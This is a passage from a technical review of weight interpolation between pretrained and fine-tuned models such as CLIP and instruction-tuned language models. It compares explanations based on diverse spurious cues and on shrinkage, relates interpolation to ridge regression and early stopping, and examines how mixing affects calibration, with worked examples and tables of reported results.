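Averaging can still help when the links either all hold or all break, if each broken link points to a category chosen at random. When they all break, p is effectively 1, and in the example with two invariant and three spurious features, a single model's error is 18.5% and the average's is 4.8%. The benefit disappears if the broken links all point to the same wrong category. Each single model then scores that category 3 and the correct one 2, and the average scores them 6 and 4, so the average makes the same error.

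The theory is thus about average performance over many possible shifts. Earlier theories of invariant features are usually about the worst possible shift, under which any model that relies on spurious features can fail, as can an average of such models. Lin and colleagues consider this standard too pessimistic to explain why averaging works so well in practice. But it is the relevant standard when somebody designs the test to mislead, or when a single common cause makes many cues indicate the same wrong answer. Averaging may then be less accurate than the better model, as it was on Kumar and colleagues' datasets with deliberately reversed cues.

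Spurious features also remain somewhat useful when their link to the label breaks at random. At p = 0.70, a patch in MultiColorMNIST indicates the correct digit 37% of the time and each wrong digit 7% of the time, so pooling many patches helps even if a network doesn't use the digit's shape. A reversed cue indicates a particular wrong category more often than the correct one, so pooling many such cues makes the error more certain.

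Another assumption is that both models learned from the same reference data, in which every spurious feature matches the label perfectly. Zero-shot CLIP learned from image-text pairs instead. This could make the account more plausible for WiSE-FT, since models trained on different data may learn different spurious cues. But fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot model's weights, which should make the two models' cues more alike.

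### Do the two CLIP models use different cues?

Lin and colleagues' direct evidence on this point is a set of heat maps showing which parts of an image most affect each model's answer. In their examples, the zero-shot and fine-tuned models use different parts, and the mixture uses a wider range. A few heat maps do not show how common this is across a test set, or whether the highlighted parts are spurious cues.

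Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) made a broader comparison in *Interpreting CLIP*. They used images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including textures, objects and scenes, and counted how many they could detect from single directions in a network's final image features. They detected 516 concepts in all three of the original zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16, the same model after fine-tuning, and a network trained only on ImageNet. They detected another 77 only in the zero-shot model.

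As fine-tuning went on, the model kept fewer of the concepts specific to the zero-shot model, while its overlap with the concepts specific to ImageNet training did not always grow much. This looks more like losing concepts than swapping them for new ones. But in the vision transformers, the direction with the most influence on the scores matched general textures such as "meshed" and "perforated" before fine-tuning, and specific scenes such as a martial arts gym or a tennis court afterward.

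Crabbé and colleagues then followed the interpolation path for many CLIP models with different pretraining data. For models pretrained on OpenAI's dataset or on LAION, two large collections of image-text pairs, accuracy on shifted data often peaked between the endpoints. For those pretrained on the smaller YFCC-15M and CC-12M collections, it rose steadily with α on both reference and shifted data. They suggest that the zero-shot versions of these models were too weak. With a ResNet-50, the average accuracies on shifted data were:

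| Pretraining data | Zero-shot (α = 0) | Fine-tuned (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 44 | 43 |
| CC-12M | 27 | 36 |
| YFCC-15M | 18 | 30 |

The theory allows for this, since a much weaker second model can lower the average's accuracy. But the two-model error formula predicts the same pattern without using features, so the pattern is not evidence for this theory over others.

In the OpenAI and LAION models, the number of encoded concepts fell gradually from the zero-shot model to the fine-tuned model, even where accuracy peaked in between. In the YFCC-15M and CC-12M models, it fell mostly after α = 0.4. These results are harder to reconcile with the idea that a mixture combines the two models' cues, because we might then expect it to encode more concepts than either endpoint.

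This is only weak evidence against the account, because a concept that a probe can detect may not affect the model's answers. Crabbé and colleagues also found high concept counts in some CLIP models that were not robust at all, and concluded that the number of concepts depends more on training with text than on robustness.

Work on linear mode connectivity raises a more serious difficulty. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) define two networks as mechanistically similar if changes to the same features leave both networks' loss unchanged. They conjecture that two trained networks rely on different features if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after their neurons are reordered. They show this for a simple network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones.

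In one experiment, networks were trained on CIFAR-10 images with an added small box whose position indicated the category, then fine-tuned on images without the box. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to its starting point and responded to changes in the images in much the same way. With a large learning rate, a loss barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned one no longer depended on the box.

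Fine-tuning on clean images can leave a spurious cue almost intact. In one set of runs, 60% of the original training images had a box whose position indicated the category, and fine-tuning used 2,500 images without the box. With a medium learning rate, the fine-tuned networks averaged 75.7% accuracy on images without the box but only 23.6% when the box was in a random position. When Lubana and colleagues replaced the picture and left the box in place, the networks still gave the category indicated by the box 83.4% of the time.

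They then added two terms to the training loss, one that forces a barrier on the straight path back to the starting weights and one that brings the features of images with and without the box closer together. Accuracy with a randomly placed box rose to 73.4%, and the networks' predictions matched the box in only 8.75% of the images with a replaced picture. In this case, the networks changed the cues they used, and averaging their weights with the starting weights would work badly.

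Lin and colleagues' explanation requires both a path on which averaging works and endpoints that use different cues. Lubana and colleagues do not rule out this combination. They conjecture that networks without a linear path between them use different cues, but they say that networks with different cues can still be linearly connected, particularly if the cues are about equally complex. But in their experiments, the fine-tuned networks that stayed connected to their starting point were mostly the ones that kept its cues.

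In the counting model's WiSE-FT example, the zero-shot and fine-tuned models had no features in common, and the mixture's accuracy was 87.7%, against 84.3% for the zero-shot model. If fine-tuning instead keeps all four of the zero-shot model's spurious features, adds two more and loses one of the two invariant features, the two models have the same accuracies as before, 84.3% and 65.0%. But an equal average of their predictions now scores 76.9%, and an equal average of their weights 73.7%, both between the accuracies of the two models. The theory produces a peak only if fine-tuning replaces many of the zero-shot model's spurious features rather than just adding to them. Neither the heat maps nor the concept counts show that it does.

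## Interpolation as shrinkage toward the starting weights

The shrinkage explanation requires only that fine-tuning moves the weights too far, so it can hold even if both models rely on the same cues. The fine-tuning data is a limited sample with some wrong labels and accidental patterns, and training fits these along with the real signal. Moving the weights part of the way back to θ0 can then remove more error than it adds.

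Consider a single weight. Suppose its best value for the task lies a distance d from its starting value, and fine-tuning moves it by d plus a random error with mean zero and variance v. A mixture moves it by α times that amount, so its expected squared error is

(1−α)²d² + α²v.

The first term is squared bias, from not moving far enough, and the second is variance, from fitting noise. Their sum is the two-model error formula with uncorrelated errors, and it is smallest at α = d²/(d² + v). With d = 1 and v = 0.5, the best α is 2/3, which gives an error of 0.33, compared with 1 before fine-tuning and 0.5 after it.

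In this example, some mixture beats both endpoints unless d or v is zero. A peak between the endpoints on the fine-tuning task is therefore weak evidence for shrinkage, and the peak's location is a better test. More training examples reduce v, so the best α should move toward 1. Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern when they fine-tuned CLIP's head on 1 to 50 images per category and averaged the results over seven datasets. The best α was small with one image per category, where the fine-tuned head did worse than the zero-shot one, and larger with more images.

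Shrinkage also explains gains on the fine-tuning task, which Lin and colleagues' theory of diverse cues does not explain. On six datasets besides ImageNet, an equal average of the zero-shot and fully fine-tuned CLIP weights beat the fine-tuned model on the task it was tuned for. Accuracy rose from 98.6% to 99.3% on CIFAR-10, for example, and from 81.9% to 84.6% on a dataset of textures.

### Interpolation, ridge regression and early stopping

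Older methods also keep a model near its starting weights. Ridge regression penalizes moving away from them, and early stopping ends training before the model fits the data completely. In linear regression, we can compare both with interpolation exactly.

Inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Let s² be their variance along one direction, w the distance the weights have moved along it, and D the distance that would fit the training data exactly. The training loss along this direction is ½s²(w − D)².

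Ridge regression toward the start adds ½λw² to the loss. At the minimum, s²(w − D) + λw = 0, so

w = D × s²/(s² + λ).

In gradient descent with step size η, each step multiplies the remaining gap D − w by 1 − ηs². After t steps from w = 0,

w = D × [1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵗ].

*Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) gives the general matrix form of this result for training that starts from an earlier task's weights. Interpolation gives w = αD. The table shows the fraction of D that each method keeps.

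| Method | Strong direction (s² = 1) | Weak direction (s² = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation, α = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| Early stopping, η = 0.1, t = 100 | 1.000 | 0.095 |

Ridge and early stopping keep most or all of the movement in the strong direction and undo about 90% of it in the weak one, while interpolation undoes half of the movement in each direction. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) similarly contrasts ridge, which shrinks some directions more than others, with uniform rescaling.

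Early stopping only approximates ridge. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes the effect of early stopping in linear regression as a quadratic penalty that depends on the data and weakens as training continues. To reproduce the last row of the table, ridge would need λ = 0.095 in the weak direction but only 0.00003 in the strong one. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends the approximate equivalence to language models that start from pretrained weights.

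Ridge is the better correction for noise. With n training examples and label noise of variance σ², the random error in D has variance σ²/(ns²), which is largest in weak directions because the examples contain little information about them. If the true displacement has the same variance ζ in every direction, the best fraction to keep is

ζ/(ζ + σ²/(ns²)) = s²/(s² + λ′), where λ′ = σ²/(nζ).

This is exactly ridge regression with penalty λ′. Interpolation must use one fraction for all directions, so it shrinks strong directions too much or weak ones too little.

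Interpolation is instead equivalent to a penalty that grows with s². With λ = s²(1−α)/α, ridge keeps the same fraction α of the change in every direction. This penalizes changes in the model's predictions on the training inputs, however much the weights change. In linear regression, interpolation is therefore equivalent to distillation toward the zero-shot model, with training targets that combine the true labels (a share of α) and the zero-shot model's outputs (a share of 1−α).

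Wortsman and colleagues compared these methods when fine-tuning CLIP's head. Mixing mostly did better than distillation, while a penalty on the distance from the zero-shot head usually did slightly worse. The equivalence with distillation isn't exact here because they used cross-entropy instead of squared error.

Ridge also contains a form of interpolation. Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *How do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied penalties that keep a network from losing earlier tasks as it learns new ones. In the simplest case, which treats all weights alike, each training step is

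θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ + ηλθ0 − η × gradient of the new task's loss.

The first two terms are a small interpolation toward θ0, repeated at every step. The gradient soon undoes this shrinkage in strong directions but barely does in weak ones. WiSE-FT interpolates once, after training, so no later gradient steps undo the shrinkage in any direction.

The penalties that Lubana and colleagues examined usually give each weight its own importance. If ηλ times a weight's importance exceeds 1, the step overshoots θ0. With elastic weight consolidation, a popular method, training became unstable when only 5 of 1.2 million weights exceeded that limit.

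Lubana and colleagues avoided the problem by making interpolation a separate step and measuring importance relative to the new task. On a sequence of flower-recognition tasks, with one pass through the data, these changes raised the method's average accuracy from 41.3% to 60.0%. But an ordinary penalty with equal importance for every weight reached 59.5%, so the separate step may account for little of that gain.

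### The overadaptation theorem

Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed theory of WiSE-FT as shrinkage in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They study what they call overadaptation, in which fine-tuning fits its data so closely that the model does worse even on the fine-tuning task. They model both stages of training as linear regression with more weights than examples.

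Pretraining finds the smallest weights that fit the first task's data exactly, which gives θ0. Plain fine-tuning finds the weights closest to θ0 that fit the second task's data exactly, which gives θ1. A third solution, θλ, comes from ridge regression that penalizes distance from θ0, and it represents fine-tuning with early stopping. Each task's true weights are the sum of a part shared by both tasks and a random part specific to that task.

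The theorem has these conditions:

- Inputs have a few strong directions and many weak ones. The fine-tuning inputs vary only in some of the directions that the pretraining inputs do, because fine-tuning covers a narrower range of material.
- The number of pretraining directions is much larger than the number of examples. Noise then spreads so thinly that fitting it exactly does little harm, which is known as benign overfitting.
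- The number of fine-tuning directions is larger than the number of examples but of the same order. Noise cannot spread thinly there, so fitting it does harm.
- The two tasks differ by an amount comparable to the label noise. The fine-tuning data also contain enough signal for θ1 to beat θ0 on the fine-tuning task.

Hao and colleagues prove three results about prediction error that hold with high probability under these conditions. The penalty λ′ is again σ²/(nζ), where σ² is now the label noise in the fine-tuning data and ζ is the variance of the part of each weight specific to the fine-tuning task.

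1. If 0 < λ ≤ 2λ′, then on the fine-tuning task θλ beats θ1, which beats θ0.
2. If 0 ≤ λ < λ′, some mixtures of θ0 and θλ beat θλ on the fine-tuning task.
3. If 0 < λ ≤ 2λ′, some mixtures of θ0 and θλ have a lower total error on the two tasks than θλ does, and θλ has a lower total than θ1.

The second result covers λ = 0, where θλ = θ1. So a mixture can beat both the pretrained model and the ordinary fine-tuned model on the fine-tuning task, as WiSE-FT does on ImageNet.

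The range of λ in that result matters because Hao and colleagues' formula for the α that minimises the fine-tuning error gives 1 at λ = λ′. With the right penalty, averaging therefore can't reduce the error on the fine-tuning task any further. The best penalty they found in their simulations was 10⁻⁴, but when they tested whether averaging helps on the fine-tuning task alone, they used 10⁻⁷ to represent the difficulty of tuning the penalty in practice.

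The two directions from the earlier table, with s² = 1 and s² = 0.01, give a small version of the theory. Take ζ = 1 and λ′ = 0.1, and suppose that θ0 makes no error on the pretraining task. Adding the errors from both directions gives:

| Weights | Fine-tuning error | Pretraining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, θ0 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Plainly fine-tuned, θ1 | 0.20 | 1.21 | 1.41 |
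| Mixture of θ0 and θ1, α = 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| Equal mixture of θ0 and that ridge solution | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Ridge, λ = 1.2 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.56 |

The mixture with α = 0.83 beats both θ0 and θ1 on the fine-tuning task, but ridge regression with the right penalty does better still. An equal mixture of θ0 and that ridge solution has the lowest total error across the two tasks, because the best weights differ between the tasks and the midpoint is the best compromise if both count equally.

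However, a much stronger ridge penalty does almost exactly as well as that mixture. The theorem allows this because it compares each mixture only with the ridge solution it came from, not with ridge at every strength. Mixing would have a clearer advantage if there were several strong directions that differed in strength, since no single ridge penalty could then keep about half of the movement in each.

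The theorem also gives no interior peak on the pretraining task. Hao and colleagues show that θ0 has a far lower error on that task than θ1, θλ or their mixtures with θ0. WiSE-FT's shifted datasets correspond to neither task. The theory can explain why a mixture beats zero-shot CLIP on sketches only if we also assume that some of what fine-tuning teaches is useful for sketches. The same algebra would then allow an interior peak on sketches, at an α that depends on the shift.

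### Averaging after fine-tuning on instructions

Hao and colleagues tested the idea on three language models, which they fine-tuned on Dolly, a dataset of instructions and responses. They used two forms of regularisation, one that penalised the size of the weights and one that penalised their distance from the pretrained weights. They measured the results with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores a model's answers to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10.

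| Fine-tuning | Averaged with pretrained weights | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | no | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Penalty on size | no | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| Penalty on size | yes | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |
| Penalty on distance | no | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| Penalty on distance | yes | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

Averaging raised the score in all six comparisons, but the gains of 0.12 and 0.07 for Llama are close to the variation between runs. When Hao and colleagues repeated the best Llama recipe with five random seeds, the averaged models scored from 5.84 to 6.01, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The lowest score matched the score without averaging. The gains of 0.16 to 0.29 for Qwen and Gemma are more convincing.

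These results test the theorem only loosely. The table has no row for averaging after plain fine-tuning, the λ = 0 case in which the theorem guarantees a gain. The penalty on weight size, which did best on Llama and Qwen, pulls the weights toward zero, whereas the theorem's ridge penalty pulls them toward θ0. Still, all the models in the table were regularised by early stopping, and averaging improved them anyway. Either this regularisation was too weak, which would be consistent with the theorem, or averaging has an effect that regularisation doesn't.

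Averaging also helped after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench score rose from 5.83 to 5.99, while its accuracy on two tests of general knowledge and common sense stayed almost the same.

### Penalties and moving averages in CLIP

Wortsman and colleagues found that gentler or shorter fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/16 did not match WiSE-FT's mixtures. Neither did adding a penalty of λ‖θ − θ0‖² to the loss, at any strength they tried. They saw a similar pattern with stronger data augmentation, which alters the training images at random.

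The comparison of ridge with interpolation suggests one reason for interpolation's advantage. Penalties and early stopping mainly undo changes in weak directions, where the fine-tuning data contain little information. Damage to the model's broader abilities may come from large changes in strong directions, which only interpolation would reverse. But CLIP is not linear, and mixing the weights also averages the predictions of two different models, which could produce the same advantage. The comparison of settings doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

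Moving averages came closer to matching interpolation. After each training step, a moving average μ becomes βμ + (1−β)θ, where β is slightly less than 1. When Wortsman and colleagues started μ at θ0, varying β moved the final model along the same curve as varying α.

After T steps, θ0 has a share of βᵀ in the average, and the rest is an average of the weights visited during training. The result is exactly a WiSE-FT mixture with α = 1 − βᵀ and that average of visited weights in place of θ1. In a run of 25,000 steps, β = 0.9999 gives α = 0.92, and β = 0.99999 gives α = 0.22.

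A moving average that leaves out θ0 is more informative. It improved accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted data, and mixing the averaged weights with θ0 could improve shifted accuracy further. Averaging over the trajectory smooths out variation between steps, so if that variation were the only problem, mixing in θ0 should have helped little.

### An early and a late checkpoint

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* also compares averaging with early stopping, using language models that solve maths problems. Dang, Baek and colleagues measured Pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is. As fine-tuning went on, Pass@1 kept rising, but Pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell, because the models gave less varied answers.

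Stopping early therefore preserves Pass@k but lowers Pass@1. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, has a similar drawback. But when Dang and colleagues averaged the weights saved after the first pass through the data with those from the end of training, some mixtures had a higher Pass@1 than the late model and a higher Pass@k than the early one. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, an equal mixture beat the late model by 5 to 7% when a vote or a scoring model chose among many sampled answers.

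Their analysis starts from the chance ρ that the model answers a given question correctly in one attempt. For that question, Pass@k is 1 − (1−ρ)ᵏ. Averaging over questions and applying Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a convex function to the function of an average, gives for k ≥ 2

mean Pass@k ≤ 1 − [(mean of 1−ρ)² + variance of ρ]^(k/2).

They call the mean of 1−ρ the bias. The variance here is the spread of ρ across questions, whereas Ramé and colleagues' decomposition uses variance across training runs.

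Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each of two questions, while another always solves the first and never solves the second. Both have a Pass@1 of 50%, but Pass@4 is 94% for the first model and 50% for the second, because extra attempts don't help if a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer.

Longer fine-tuning lowered the bias but raised the variance by pushing ρ toward 0 or 1. A higher temperature lowered the variance but raised the bias. Only averaging the weights lowered both. The inequality explains why lowering both should help Pass@k, but it is only an upper bound, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement. It also doesn't explain why averaging the weights lowers both.

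In the linear model, such a mixture can differ from the weights at every stopping point. With the same two directions and a step size of 0.1, an equal mixture of the weights from steps 10 and 1,000 covers 83% of the distance in the strong direction and 32% in the weak one. Training reaches 83% in the strong direction at about step 17, when it has covered only 2% in the weak one. This difference does not imply that the mixture performs better.

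### Fine-tuning that leaves less to undo

If interpolation works by undoing damage, it should help less when fine-tuning does less damage. Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025) provide a test in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*. Their method, DiVE, builds on FLYP, which fine-tunes both of CLIP's encoders with the same kind of loss used in pretraining.

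DiVE also uses about three million image-caption pairs that are not part of the fine-tuning task. It measures how the embedding of each image and caption moves during fine-tuning, and penalises differences in the distance and direction of these movements. The embeddings can all shift together, but their relative positions should stay almost the same. The correlation between pairwise distances before and after fine-tuning was 0.981 with DiVE and 0.825 with FLYP.

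Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, then tested it on the five shifted datasets and on ten unrelated classification tasks. They chose α for the mixtures using ImageNet validation data.

| Model | ImageNet | Shifted average | Average on ten other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| FLYP | 82.2 | 59.5 | 49.5 |
| FLYP, mixed with zero-shot | 82.5 | 62.3 | 57.3 |
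| DiVE | 82.5 | 63.2 | 63.7 |
| DiVE, mixed with zero-shot | 82.6 | 63.5 | 64.6 |

Interpolation raised FLYP's accuracy under distribution shift by 2.8 points and DiVE's by only 0.3. On the ten other tasks, the gains were 7.8 and 0.9 points. Shrinkage predicts this pattern if DiVE avoids most of the damage that interpolation would otherwise repair. On those ten tasks, the zero-shot model was still more accurate than both mixtures, much as the pretrained model remains best on the pretraining task in Hao and colleagues' theory.

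The gain may also be small because the mixture was chosen for ImageNet accuracy and may not be the best one for shifted data. If so, the table understates what interpolation can add to DiVE. The training may also have made the two models' errors more alike, as with Xiao and colleagues' masked images, in which case averaging the models would help less.

DiVE's results are also evidence against a simple version of shrinkage in which only the distance from the start matters. Suzuki and colleagues compared DiVE with SnD, which penalises any movement of the image embeddings from their original positions. SnD scored 60.7 on the shifted data and 54.4 on the ten other tasks, well below DiVE on both. Strengthening SnD's penalty improved accuracy on the other tasks but severely reduced accuracy on ImageNet. DiVE lets the embeddings move as long as they move together, and it kept more of the model's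 original abilities without that drop in ImageNet accuracy.

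## Confidence and calibration along the interpolation path

Fine-tuning changes both a model's answers and its confidence in them. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 in Lin and colleagues' experiments was right 37% of the time, yet its average confidence was over 70%. Mixing in the zero-shot weights might bring such a model's confidence closer to its accuracy. The gap in confidence between the two models might also change which answers the averaged model gives, and therefore its accuracy. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the other.

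### Measuring confidence

A classifier turns its scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Its confidence in an answer is the highest of these probabilities. In a well-calibrated model, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into M bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, give the standard formula:

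ECE = Σ (n_m/n) × |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), and answers another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 26 right (65%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Its overall confidence is 78% and its overall accuracy is 74%, a gap of only 0.04, because overconfidence in one bin partly offsets underconfidence in the other. The ECE cannot be smaller than the overall gap, so the fine-tuned model's ECE on ImageNet-A must be at least 0.33.

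A low ECE does not make a model useful. With two equally common categories, a model that guesses at random and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE of zero.

Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, divides all the scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. T is usually chosen on held-out reference data. Lin and colleagues use the scores (2, 1, 1), which give the first category a probability of 58%. Multiplying the scores by 5 raises that probability to 99%, and dividing by T = 5 brings it back to 58%. Temperature scaling never changes an answer because it keeps the scores in the same order.

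Correcting a model's overconfidence evenly across all images therefore cannot produce an interior peak in accuracy, though it can produce an interior minimum in the loss. Suppose two models give identical answers to a two-category task and are right 80% of the time. The zero-shot model always scores its chosen category 0.5 above the other, which is too cautious, and the fine-tuned model always scores it 5 above, which is far too confident. Their cross-entropy losses are 0.57 and 1.01. Mixing their scores with α = 0.2 gives a lead of about 1.4 and a loss of 0.50, which is lower than either model's, but accuracy is still 80%. A dip in the loss along the path is thus weaker evidence of better answers than a peak in accuracy.

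### Why fine-tuning inflates the scores

Take one training image with scores s_k, and let y be its correct category. Multiplying all the scores by c gives a cross-entropy loss of

L(c) = −c·s_y + ln Σ exp(c·s_k),

and its slope is

dL/dc = −(s_y − Σ p_k s_k),

where p_k are the model's probabilities. The sum is the average score under those probabilities. If the correct category already has the highest score, s_y is above that average and the slope is negative, so larger scores always lower the loss. Once a model classifies every training image correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by inflating its scores without changing a single answer. On shifted data the model makes more mistakes, but it states them with the inflated confidence it learned in training.

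Lv and colleagues observed something like this while adapting CLIP to recognise car models with a method that trains prompts for both encoders. They measured the "logit shift", the average absolute difference between the adapted and original models' logits (scores before they become probabilities) for an image. At first, accuracy rose quickly, the shift was small and the ECE fell. Then accuracy on the training categories levelled off, but the logits kept changing and the ECE began to rise. Late in training, accuracy on car models left out of the training fell while the ECE kept rising.

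Their remedy multiplies each image's scores by a factor that gets smaller as the shift grows, and it improved calibration for five adaptation methods on 11 datasets. The factor can exceed 1, because some of the adapted models' predictions were underconfident. Lv and colleagues call the training curves illustrative rather than causal. For example, a large shift and a high ECE could both result from overtraining.

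Interpolation reduces the same quantity. If only the head changes, the logit shift is exactly proportional to α. But interpolation reverses the useful early changes along with the later ones. It can also change the model's answers, whereas Lv and colleagues' correction never does.

*Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) attributes the overconfidence of adapted CLIP models to the range of their scores, meaning the gap between the highest and lowest. Earlier work on fully supervised networks had attributed overconfidence to the norm, the length of the score vector. But adding the same positive number to a set of non-negative scores increases the norm without changing any probability, while multiplying the scores by a number above 1 widens the range and raises the top probability. In the paper's measurements, adapted CLIP models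 had smaller norms than zero-shot CLIP but wider ranges and worse calibration. Rescaling each image's scores to the zero-shot model's range reduced the calibration error while largely preserving accuracy.

The argument against the norm is convincing, but the range is also only a proxy for confidence. The scores (2, 1, 1) have a range of 1 and give a top probability of 58%, while (2, 2, 0) have a range of 2 and give only 47%. A wider range implies more confidence if training stretches all the scores in about the same proportion, which is the case their proof covers. This study and the one by Lv and colleagues both examine light adaptation, mostly through trained prompts or small added modules, so neither directly shows what happens when fine-tuning changes the whole image encoder.

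### Does fine-tuning harm CLIP's calibration?

The two versions of the broadest comparison of fully fine-tuned CLIP models contradict each other on calibration. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models, 32 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and 127 other classifiers, and wrote that fine-tuned models tend to have higher accuracy and lower calibration error. In the expanded version, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), which covers 84 zero-shot and 44 fine-tuned CLIP models, they wrote that fine-tuning consistently raises both accuracy and calibration error on all the test sets.

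The first version probably contains a wording mistake, because it describes a trade-off between calibration and classification even though lower calibration error would mean that both improve. "Lower calibration error" may have been meant as "lower calibration". Both versions also report that zero-shot CLIP is better calibrated than fine-tuned CLIP after temperature scaling. Before scaling, "some" fine-tuned models are better calibrated than their zero-shot counterparts in the first version, and "few" are in the second.

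Zero-shot CLIP is not always well calibrated. Models pretrained on an 80-million-pair subset of LAION were much worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. A ViT-B/16 pretrained on two billion LAION pairs had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.13, which fell to 0.05 when Tu and colleagues fitted a temperature on half of ImageNet's validation images. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 had an average ECE of about 0.06 both before and after temperature scaling.

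A temperature fitted on ImageNet also improved zero-shot CLIP's calibration on shifted data, including ImageNet-A. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the same method matched the fine-tuned model's confidence to its accuracy on ImageNet, but on ImageNet-A the model was still over 60% confident and less than 40% accurate. A single temperature cannot correct this because the model's overconfidence grows with the shift.

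### Calibration of mixtures

Averaging two models' scores lowers confidence most where the models disagree on the answer, which means at least one of them is wrong. A single temperature cannot do this. If the models agree on the highest and lowest categories, the range of their averaged scores is the average of their ranges. Otherwise it is smaller. For example, if one model gives the scores (10, 5, 5) and the other gives (5, 10, 5), each is 99% confident in a different answer, but their average, (7.5, 7.5, 5), gives each of those answers a probability of 48%.

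Averaging two well-calibrated models can also produce an underconfident one. Suppose both models independently favour the same category with 73% confidence, in a task with two equally common categories. That category is correct 88% of the time, but averaging the models' scores leaves the confidence at 73%.

Tu and colleagues' results for WiSE-FT do not support the claim that mixtures are better calibrated than both endpoints. They applied several fine-tuning methods to four of OpenAI's CLIP models. WiSE-FT slightly increased calibration error, but scaling the scores by a single temperature largely removed the increase, so the problem was mostly in their overall scale. The increase could be overconfidence left over from fine-tuning or underconfidence from averaging. FLYP, the method that DiVE builds on, remained overconfident.

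The improvement over the fine-tuned endpoint is much clearer in language models. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mixed base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using "instruction-tuned" for any training that makes a model more helpful or safe. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, seven Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 base models had ECEs between 0.02 and 0.07. Tuning raised these to between 0.33 and 0.66, although accuracy changed by at most three points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, tuning raised the Gemma models' average confidence from around 40% to over 90%.

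Hu and colleagues mostly used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. Linear interpolation also gave a better combination of accuracy and calibration than a straight trade-off between the endpoints would. The table shows two of their spherical mixtures of Llama-3.1-8B. BBH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

| Test | α | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Mixture accuracy | Tuned ECE | Mixture ECE |
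|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 0.9 | 46.5 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 0.198 | 0.074 |
| GPQA | 0.7 | 31.5 | 29.1 | 33.0 | 0.320 | 0.065 |

On BBH, restoring only 10% of the base weights removed more than half of the tuned model's calibration error and barely changed accuracy. On GPQA, the mixture was also more accurate than both the base and tuned models. Larger models gained more accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, the best mixtures of the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models beat the tuned versions by more than 4 points and the base models by at least 1.4 and 2.4 points, respectively. The best α for MMLU-Pro and GPQA settled around 0.4 to 0.5 as the models grew.

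Hu and colleagues describe the recovery of calibration as partial, so the base model generally remains the better calibrated endpoint. They also contrast mixing with temperature scaling, which cannot improve accuracy. Mixing has an advantage there, but a tuned model with a well-chosen temperature might still match the mixture's calibration.

Confidence matters more directly when the right answer is a distribution. SimBench tests how well a model predicts the spread of human responses, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on one response does badly even if it picks the most common one. Unlike in ordinary classification, less extreme probabilities can raise the score without changing the top answer. The best mixture scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the tuned model and 7.7 for the base model.

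Mixtures can be better calibrated than both endpoints when the endpoints are equally overconfident. Kiss and colleagues measured this for mixtures of separately trained image classifiers, whose accuracy peaks narrowly near each endpoint. They chose the mixing proportions for accuracy on a validation set, then measured the expected calibration error (ECE) on separate test images.

| Training | Single networks | Weight average | Score average | Probability average |
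|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 epochs | 0.028 and 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| 250 epochs | 0.033 and 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.015 |

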